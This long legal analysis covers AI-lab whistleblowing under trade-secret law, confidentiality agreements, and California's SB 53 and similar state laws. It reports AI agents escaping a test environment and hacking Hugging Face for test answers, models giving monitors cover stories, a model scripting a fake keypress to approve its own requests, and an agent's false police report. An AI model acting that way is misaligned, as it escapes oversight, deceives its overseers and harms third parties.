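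Section 1836 sets out the civil remedies. A court can order the researcher not to disclose the secret, or to take steps to protect it. It can award the company its actual loss, plus any gain she made that the loss doesn't already include. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice that amount. On a loss of $10 million, she could then owe up to $30 million plus the company's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize property, such as a laptop, before its owner has had a hearing.

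Large awards under the Act have mostly involved business rivals. In 2020, Motorola Solutions won a verdict of about $764.6 million against its competitor Hytera for trade-secret and copyright violations, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles. The court later reduced the award to $543.7 million. A whistleblower who has sold nothing has no profits to hand over, and her employer may find it hard to quantify its loss. The cost of being sued is a more realistic worry. There were more than 9,500 cases under the Act in its first ten years, according to the same article.

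Criminal charges are much rarer. WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* reports that 47 people were charged with trade-secret theft across the United States between 2019 and 2022. The criminal offence, in section 1832 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also requires more than a civil claim does. The accused must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. A researcher who warns the public and gains nothing doesn't fit that description well, since she wants nobody to profit. Her position would be worse if she had just accepted a job at a rival or was selling her story.

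Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act provides for up to 15 years in prison for anyone who takes or passes on a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Congress made no exception for safety reports to a friendly country's regulator, although it hardly wrote the section with them in mind. The Act applies to American citizens and permanent residents even when they act abroad.

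### The immunity for confidential reports

Congress wrote an exception for whistleblowers into section 1833(b). It protects an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local government official or to an attorney. She must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees.

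*In confidence* means that she gives the information to someone on the understanding that it stays private. A meeting with an investigator would qualify, but a submission to an agency's public comment page would not, even though an official will read it.

The protection covers disclosure only to a government official or an attorney. A researcher may reach the official "directly or indirectly", so her lawyer can pass the material on. Journalists, academics and safety charities aren't included, however careful they are with secrets. The words "Federal, State, or local" also seem to exclude foreign bodies such as the European Union's AI Office, although European law has its own trade-secret exceptions.

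The word *solely* limits the purpose of the disclosure. A person who sends a file to the authorities and also uses it to set up a competing business has immunity for the first act at most. The question is harder when a researcher has mixed motives, perhaps because she is angry about a lost promotion. At least one federal judge has held that impure motives don't matter if the secret goes only to the permitted recipients.

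Because the immunity refers to *a suspected violation of law*, the researcher doesn't have to be right or have proof. But she must suspect that somebody has broken a law, and a company training a model that its safeguards can't contain may not be breaking one. Suppose she tells a federal official, in confidence, that a new model can break into well-defended systems and that the company plans to use it widely on Monday. If she doesn't suspect that anyone has broken a law, the immunity as worded doesn't cover her. But if she suspects that executives have lied to investors about the model, it covers a disclosure made to report the lie.

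This leaves a gap at the beginning, when she doesn't yet know whether the conduct is legal. Talking to a lawyer about a suspected breach counts as investigating it. If she starts by saying she has no idea whether the conduct is illegal, the conversation is less certain to qualify, although a judge could reasonably treat it as part of the same investigation. She can reduce the risk by describing the problem in general terms until the lawyer has identified a law that may apply.

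The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal, which the public can't read. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may show the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if she files it under seal and doesn't otherwise disclose it without a court order.

The immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so an employer can still try to sue a whistleblower for breach of contract or for taking its property. Congress also specified that the immunity doesn't excuse acts that other laws forbid, such as accessing material without authorisation.

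### How courts have applied the immunity

The first reported decision, *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), came from the federal district court in Massachusetts. Timothy Loftus was a director at Unum, an insurance company. In September 2016 the company's lawyers interviewed him as part of an internal investigation into its claims practices. Over the following days, security cameras recorded him leaving the office with boxes and bags, and he also took his work laptop. He later returned the laptop but not the documents he had taken. When Unum sued, Loftus replied that he had given them to his lawyer to report and investigate unlawful conduct, the purpose the immunity was meant to protect.

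Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the case. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to establish with facts, and found that those facts were missing. Loftus had filed no whistleblower suit, and the judge couldn't tell which documents he had taken, whether all of them had gone to the lawyer, or what else he might do with them. The judge ordered Loftus and the lawyer to hand the documents to the court by the next day, destroy their copies, and not give the documents to anyone else without the court's permission. He based that order on Unum's claim that Loftus had wrongly kept its property, and didn't decide who would win on trade secrets.

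In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the law professor Peter Menell criticized the decision. He argued that immunity is supposed to spare a whistleblower the lawsuit itself, not just help her win it as a defence would. Under the judge's approach, an employer can put any whistleblower through an expensive case by questioning her motives. Menell also thought it odd to count it against Loftus that he had not filed a lawsuit, since most whistleblower cases begin with a private investigation. He proposed that once an employee swears that she disclosed the material only to a lawyer or official for a permitted purpose, the employer should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary.

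Menell is persuasive about what Congress wanted, but the judge had some reason for caution. The boxes probably contained customers' health records, and Loftus had not made clear what violation he suspected. An AI researcher who removed a large collection of files would invite the same suspicion. A researcher who gave her lawyer a two-page account of a particular breach would be much easier to protect.

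Later cases have depended largely on such facts. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), an employee suing a drug company for discrimination had given her lawyers more than 22,000 pages, and the company countersued over them. The judge dismissed the trade-secret claim, which the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2018) believed was the first such dismissal. The firm saw no contradiction with *Unum* because Christian had already filed a lawsuit, which let the judge see why her lawyers had the documents. In *Argos v. Young*, an employee's lawyer had filed a whistleblower suit, but the company said that much of what the employee took was unrelated to it. Mondaq reports that the court would not grant immunity at that early stage.

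The most helpful decision for whistleblowers is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, which did outside audit work for the energy company FirstEnergy. After a bribery scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary became public, he downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The companies said that he took 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him, and that some were unrelated to his work.

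Judge Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade-secret claims before the parties exchanged evidence. He agreed that immunity is an affirmative defence, but the companies had attached to their own complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer stated that the files had gone only to him and, through him, to the government. The companies could only speculate that Pircio had told anyone else. They also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it by exceeding one's permissions. The judge thought it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over a document and then punish him for obtaining it, and he noted that the Act's list of "improper means" doesn't mention exceeding one's access. Another judge could disagree, because the definition begins with "includes", so the list may be only a set of examples.

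The judge dismissed the remaining Ohio-law claims against Pircio only because they no longer belonged in federal court, so the companies could bring them again in state court. Other district judges also don't have to follow the ruling. A researcher who does what Pircio did has a good argument for immunity, but she can't count on the case ending quickly.

Employers must tell employees about the immunity in any contract on trade secrets or confidential information signed or updated since 11 May 2016. A reference to a separate reporting policy is enough. An employer that gives no notice can't collect exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act. In the $10 million example, the most she could owe falls from $30 million plus fees to $10 million. The employer can still win ordinary damages and a court order, so the penalty for not giving notice is modest. Giving notice can also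 limit the employer's contract claims. Pircio's contract incorporated the immunity, so the judge held that Clearsulting could not sue him for breach over the protected disclosure.

### Confidentiality agreements and public policy

A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids an employee to reveal company information. It can cover information with no economic value, which trade-secret law might not protect. For example, a company might fail to prove that the absence of a safeguard is a trade secret but still show that an employee promised not to discuss it.

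Courts refuse to enforce contract terms when doing so would defeat an important public interest. Lawyers call such terms void as against public policy. This doctrine protects some reports to the government. Crowell & Moring's *Whistleblower Rebuffs Counterclaim for Disclosing Confidential Information* (2016) describes a case in which a former LifeWatch employee disclosed protected patient information in a suit about fraud on the government. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed LifeWatch's claim against the employee in 2016, finding that public policy protected the disclosure. The law firm also warned that courts had yet to define clearly which documents a whistleblower may take.

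The same Illinois court took a different view of the press in August 2025. Joshua Callington was an auditor at UL, a company that checks suppliers' working conditions for its customers. He was a named source for a New York Times article about auditors who failed to find migrant child labour, and he gave the newspaper confidential documents. UL found that he had moved more than 76,000 documents into his own possession, fired him, and sued him for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, among other things.

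Callington asked the court to strike out the complaint because it attacked his speech on a matter of public interest. Judge Andrea Wood agreed about the public interest but denied his request. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), she held that laws protecting reports to government authorities don't establish a public policy in favour of giving an employer's confidential information to a newspaper. This was an early ruling, and UL still had to prove its claims. The number of documents can't have helped Callington, but the judge's reasoning would also apply to a single document.

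California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further for some AI researchers. Developers may not use a contract to stop employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks from telling certain authorities or managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. A contract term that forbids such a report is therefore unenforceable. But the federal immunity for trade secrets still requires a suspected violation of law, so if a report contains a trade secret and describes only a lawful danger, a court would have to decide how the two rules fit together. A researcher can mostly avoid that problem by describing the danger without revealing the technical secret.

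### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism that reveals no secret. Many employers ask departing employees to sign one in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI's agreements in 2023 and 2024 were unusual because the company threatened to take back equity that employees had already earned.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs by right, over time. Under its exit documents, departing staff had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The release came with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, which the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox on 17 May 2024. The terms forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (passage quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the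 agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He had no regulator's order or court ruling to rely on, and he left without knowing whether he would keep the money. Because he refused, he could speak about the agreement when others could not.

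Others had signed. Jacob Hilton, who had left on good terms about a year earlier, wrote that he accepted the agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", The Decoder reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had never taken anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone was enough to make Hilton sign.

Altman apologised in a post the day after Piper's article appeared. He said that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it, according to the text reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company papers that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity,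 and that the documents gave the company sweeping power over that equity. Other senior executives had signed the exit papers. According to Gizmodo, some employees had only a week to choose between signing and losing their equity.

The terms were in the company's basic documents for more than a year, and its leaders had signed them, though a signature doesn't prove that Altman had read every clause. In April 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was working for Anthropic by then, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so readers should take both facts into account.

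Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, would not cancel vested equity, and would release former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a collection of statements by former staff, one former employee confirms receiving an email about this release.

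A lawyer had told the same former employee that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. One likely reason is that a contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering equity that people already owned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But a departing researcher with a week to decide could hardly have tested this in court without risking most of her savings. Publicity gave Kokotajlo's colleagues a remedy long before litigation would have.

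### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. The next month, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They complained that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, and that the company had made employees waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit process.

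The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can break the rule even if the company has never sued or silenced anyone. Arnold & Porter counts 34 SEC enforcement actions against public and private companies over overly restrictive agreements.

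The rule strongly protects a narrow group of reports. It would cover a researcher who believes that her company has deceived investors about an unreleased model, but not if the company has told investors the truth and the only problem is that the model is dangerous. A complaint to the SEC is also not a finding that OpenAI broke the rule.

### The terms that companies use now

The Information has reported that OpenAI removed the policy tying vested equity to non-disparagement agreements, and that it later updated its procedure for whistleblower complaints after Anthropic took similar steps. In 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

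Ordinary confidentiality duties remain. Neither company gave its employees permission to publish test results, and an outsider can't infer what an individual contract contains from a promise to stop using one kind of clause. A researcher may have signed an employment contract, an equity plan, a severance agreement and later amendments, each with different terms. She has to read them together, because a clause allowing reports to the government might be in a different document from the restriction.

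Equity can discourage disclosure even without a gag clause. Employees usually lose their unvested shares if they are dismissed, and a private company may also control when former staff can sell the shares they keep.

An arbitration clause requires an employee to take disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It matters mostly after retaliation, since she can still report to a regulator. But if the company dismisses her for reporting, there may be no public trial at which colleagues could learn what she reported or how the company responded. Federal law already bars companies from enforcing these clauses against retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a statute on corporate fraud. Sayidali and colleagues write that the AI whistleblower proposals before Congress in August 2026 would extend such a ban to workers at AI companies.

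### Whether whistleblower laws expose trade secrets

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. The worry has some basis. An employee may misjudge what is relevant and hand over training methods along with a safety complaint. An official who sees them may later take a job at a rival, and a government database may be easier to break into than the company's own. A single file leaked from a frontier developer could be worth more than all the trade secrets most companies hold.

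Menell argues in his CLS Blue Sky Blog article that Congress dealt with this problem in 2016 by limiting who may receive the information. The law requires officials to protect trade secrets, and attorneys have professional duties of confidentiality, so a secret reported to either should not reach a competitor. The courts have kept to that limit. Pircio had immunity because his files went to a lawyer and the SEC, while Callington could be sued because he disclosed information to a newspaper.

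The reply is convincing about who may receive a secret, but some agencies' computers may still be insecure. That risk is a good reason to keep model weights and working attacks out of a report, and to let agencies examine them securely at the company if they must, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid the report altogether.

The companies' argument also does little to justify limiting the trade-secret immunity to reports of suspected violations of law. The main bill before Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security even where no law forbids the conduct. If Congress extended the immunity in the same way but still required disclosures to be made in confidence, the same officials and attorneys would receive the information under the same duties. They would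 receive more reports, some of them mistaken. But a training method disclosed in a report of a legal danger would be no more likely to leak from an investigator's office than one disclosed in a report of a suspected violation.

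## Why the police can rarely act, and when a capability jump breaks a law

The federal trade-secret immunity protects a researcher only if she suspects that somebody has broken a law, so her legal position depends partly on whether the company has broken one. The police can seldom help her because training a dangerous model is rarely a crime, and most of the duties a frontier developer might breach are civil duties, which regulators and state attorneys general enforce.

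### What police need before they can act

Police investigate suspected crimes, and a test result is seldom evidence of one. Suppose a researcher tells a detective in San Francisco that her company's new model solves twice as many hacking problems as the last one and that nobody has tightened the safeguards. The detective will want to know what crime was committed and who the victim was, and the researcher can't name either. The police would generally need a warrant to search the company's servers, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

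Jurisdiction and expertise are also obstacles. The company's office may be in San Francisco, its computers in Texas and the people at risk in another country, so a city police force could do little even about a real offence. A detective would struggle to tell whether the score reflects a dangerous ability or a fault in the grading program. Even the developer's specialists can get this wrong.

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer published on 16 September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad American requirement for developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Most of the duties they found arise only after something has gone wrong. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material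 to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. The main exceptions are the new state laws on frontier AI, especially California's SB 53. The European Union's AI Act imposes separate duties.

### When a criminal report fits

A researcher who learns of a capability jump may also learn of a crime, most likely computer intrusion. If people at the company use a model to break into someone else's systems, or know its agents are doing so and don't stop them, she can report it to the FBI, which investigates hacking across state lines.

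It is less clear that anyone has committed a crime when a model breaks in by itself during a careless test. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody can prosecute a model. Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could use existing fraud and cybercrime laws by arguing that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Prosecutors could argue this more easily if an employee could show that managers had read about earlier break-ins and carried on.

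Lying to investors about a model can be fraud. An executive who tells them a model passed its safety tests, knowing it failed, may have broken securities law if the lie would matter to someone deciding whether to buy shares. The SEC takes reports of such lies and brings civil cases, while the Justice Department prosecutes criminal ones. If the company misled customers about safeguards, the Federal Trade Commission could bring a civil case under consumer protection law.

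The FBI also investigates the theft of model weights. The company is the victim and will often report the theft itself, so a researcher has reason to step in mainly if managers are keeping it secret.

Sending restricted technology abroad without a licence can break export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. These rules change often. In May 2025 the department said it would drop a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. So a researcher who sees weights going to a foreign partner will need a lawyer to tell her whether the transfer requires a licence.

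Police can respond to an immediate danger to life before anybody has identified an offence. If an agent is interfering with a hospital's computers, calls to the emergency number and the FBI could lead someone to warn the hospital, even if the officers who answer can do nothing about the model. A forecast that the model might help someone build a weapon within a year, however serious, is not an immediate danger of this kind.

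### The Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to OpenAI's account, summarised in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

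California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

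While the agents were still contained, an employee who thought the test environment was weak had no crime to report, but she might have had something to tell a regulator. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. An employee who could compare those assurances with what she saw at work could have reported a possible deception to the attorney general before any agent attacked anything.

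Once agents began to misuse outside systems, anyone who noticed it in the logs could have reported a suspected intrusion to the FBI. It would have been more useful to press the company to cut the agents off and warn the systems' owners. But if OpenAI missed the signs altogether, no employee could have done either.

The attack gave investigators a victim, a time and a set of logs to work with, and Hugging Face could itself report the crime. Outsiders knew much less about the other incidents. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. Bonta also complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages. An employee who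 knew which records existed could have told investigators what to ask for.

Bonta sued under two general California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights shared by a whole community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two named defendants to pay $2,500 for each of its violations of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so the orders probably matter more. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent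 reports the company has published since July.

No court has ruled on these claims. In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that developing such models without the necessary safeguards is unlawful because it endangers the public. If the courts agree, a researcher who sees a similar danger elsewhere could more often say that she suspects a violation of law, and the trade-secret immunity would cover more of what she might tell an official. But a judge could also limit the claim to intrusions that have already happened.

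Four nonprofit groups had sued five AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other reported incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

### The duties in California's SB 53

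A capability jump can lead to a violation of SB 53 because the law gives developers specific duties. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in its own work. Suppose the framework allows a model that can build cyberattacks without human help to run only on isolated machines. If a new snapshot passes that threshold and the company gives 2,000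 engineers access from their ordinary laptops, it has broken the law, whereas without SB 53 it would only have broken a published promise.

The legislature let each company choose its own thresholds, and a vague framework is hard to breach. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The researcher needs to check which document the law applies to, because a company may publish one framework to satisfy the law and keep a separate voluntary policy with stricter promises.

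SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A capability jump can make an old claim false. If tests in May show that a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the company can't safely repeat in June its earlier claim that none of its models can. It has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Saying nothing about the new model doesn't breach this rule.

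The closest thing to a duty to report an unpublished jump is SB 53's requirement that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. If a developer on the three-month schedule had sent a summary on 1 February and begun using a similar model on 24 February, its next summary would not have been due until 1 May, more than nine weeks later. The summaries are confidential, so a researcher may not know whether her company's summary mentioned the result that worries her. SB 53 also requires a public transparency report, but only when a developer makes a new model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't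 trigger it.

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company has no duty to report a catastrophic danger as such, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken a law. A researcher who can name the duty her company has breached therefore gives the state a much stronger basis for acting than one who can describe only the danger.

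### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and come from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, so a model that has never left the company can pose one. It must be a risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law sets no minimum probability. A 1% chance of thousands of deaths is arguably material, but a company could dispute that.

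All of that harm must come from a single incident. If a model helped criminals steal $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate attacks, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI worries about a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. Because SB 53 doesn't define "incident", a researcher's lawyer might argue that attacks exploiting the same flaw on the same day count as one.

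The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

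The second item leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs. The risk that an amateur could use a new model to shut down a power grid falls outside that item as long as the amateur directs the attack, however much damage results. This is a large gap, because some of the most striking recent capability jumps have been in hacking, and criminals are among the people most likely to exploit them. The boundary is unclear when someone types a single instruction and leaves an agent to work for two days, because there is a good argument that nobody is then meaningfully supervising it.

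SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Under the law, a model therefore poses no catastrophic risk by reciting a published biology textbook, but it might by correcting the mistakes of someone trying to make a weapon.

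### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police.

A capability jump is not an incident by itself. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require harm that has already happened:

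1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour during a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

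Under the first item, if a foreign spy copies the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company need not report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody gets hurt, even though the theft is a matter for the FBI. The Institute for Law & AI quotes wording that also counts damage to property, but the enacted text does not include it.

Deception is the kind of incident most relevant to an unreleased model, because it can count even if nobody was harmed. The employees who spoke to Axios in November said that the most advanced models sometimes give the people monitoring them a cover story. If that happened outside a test for deception, the company may have had to report it, depending largely on whether it involved a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. An early version of Mythos Preview wrote a script that imitated a human keypress to approve its own requests. That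 was arguably deceptive, but Anthropic could reply that one such script hardly changed that risk.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the item on deception could apply. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not help the company, because the attack began during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers didn't demonstrate a greater risk of mass death. If that is right, this rule did not require OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents so far, which may help explain why Bonta turned to broader laws.

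Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Being able to report this way does not by itself mean that the law protects an employee who does so.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including its definitions. Neither law was in force in early December 2026. The comparison below is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

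| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
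| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every quarter, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

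New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't postpone its report by prolonging an internal inquiry. New York also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas California requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. The added detail may make it a little easier to show that a company has departed from its framework in New York.

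All three states let companies write their own safety rules but require them to be open about them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair reason to let developers set the thresholds, but transparency gives outsiders little help if nobody checks what a developer publishes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

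Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. From 2028, large developers must pay an independent auditor to examine each year whether they have substantially complied with the law. The auditor may see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, although the company can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. A good auditor could therefore find a missing safeguard without any employee disclosing it. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

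### Which companies the laws cover

Lists from early 2026 of the developers SB 53 covers are out of date. In January, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, so xAI's own sales no longer determine whether it counts as large.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX are now almost certainly all large frontier developers. In their November suit, the nonprofit groups called these five the "Frontier AI Companies", a label of their own. Each company or its corporate group easily passes the revenue test. The computing threshold is harder to check from outside because companies seldom publish how much computing they used. But OpenAI and xAI had passed it by January, and it is hard to see how the others could have built competing models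 since then with much less.

Amazon and Microsoft also have the revenue and train their own models, but an outsider can't easily tell whether any of those models has passed 10^26 operations. An employee may be able to find out. Under SB 53, the total includes the computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

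## Preparing a report: advice, evidence and personal risk

Before a researcher reports anything outside her normal work, she has good reason to ask a lawyer whether a missing safeguard breaches SB 53 or a reassuring announcement amounts to fraud. Meanwhile, she can work out what evidence exists and what she stands to lose.

### Independent legal advice

The company's lawyers can't give her this advice because they represent the company. Attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer out of a court case, usually covers what an employee tells the company's lawyers in an internal investigation. But that privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up and pass her account to a regulator or use it against her. She may still choose to report a danger to the legal department, but she shouldn't ask it what might happen to her if she does.

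The privilege covering her communications with her own lawyer has limits too. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) applied the usual test, which protects communications between client and attorney only if they intend to keep them confidential, actually do so, and are communicating for the purpose of legal advice. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out his defence and then shown the results to his lawyers. Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to pass users' data to third parties, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. He also ruled that sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

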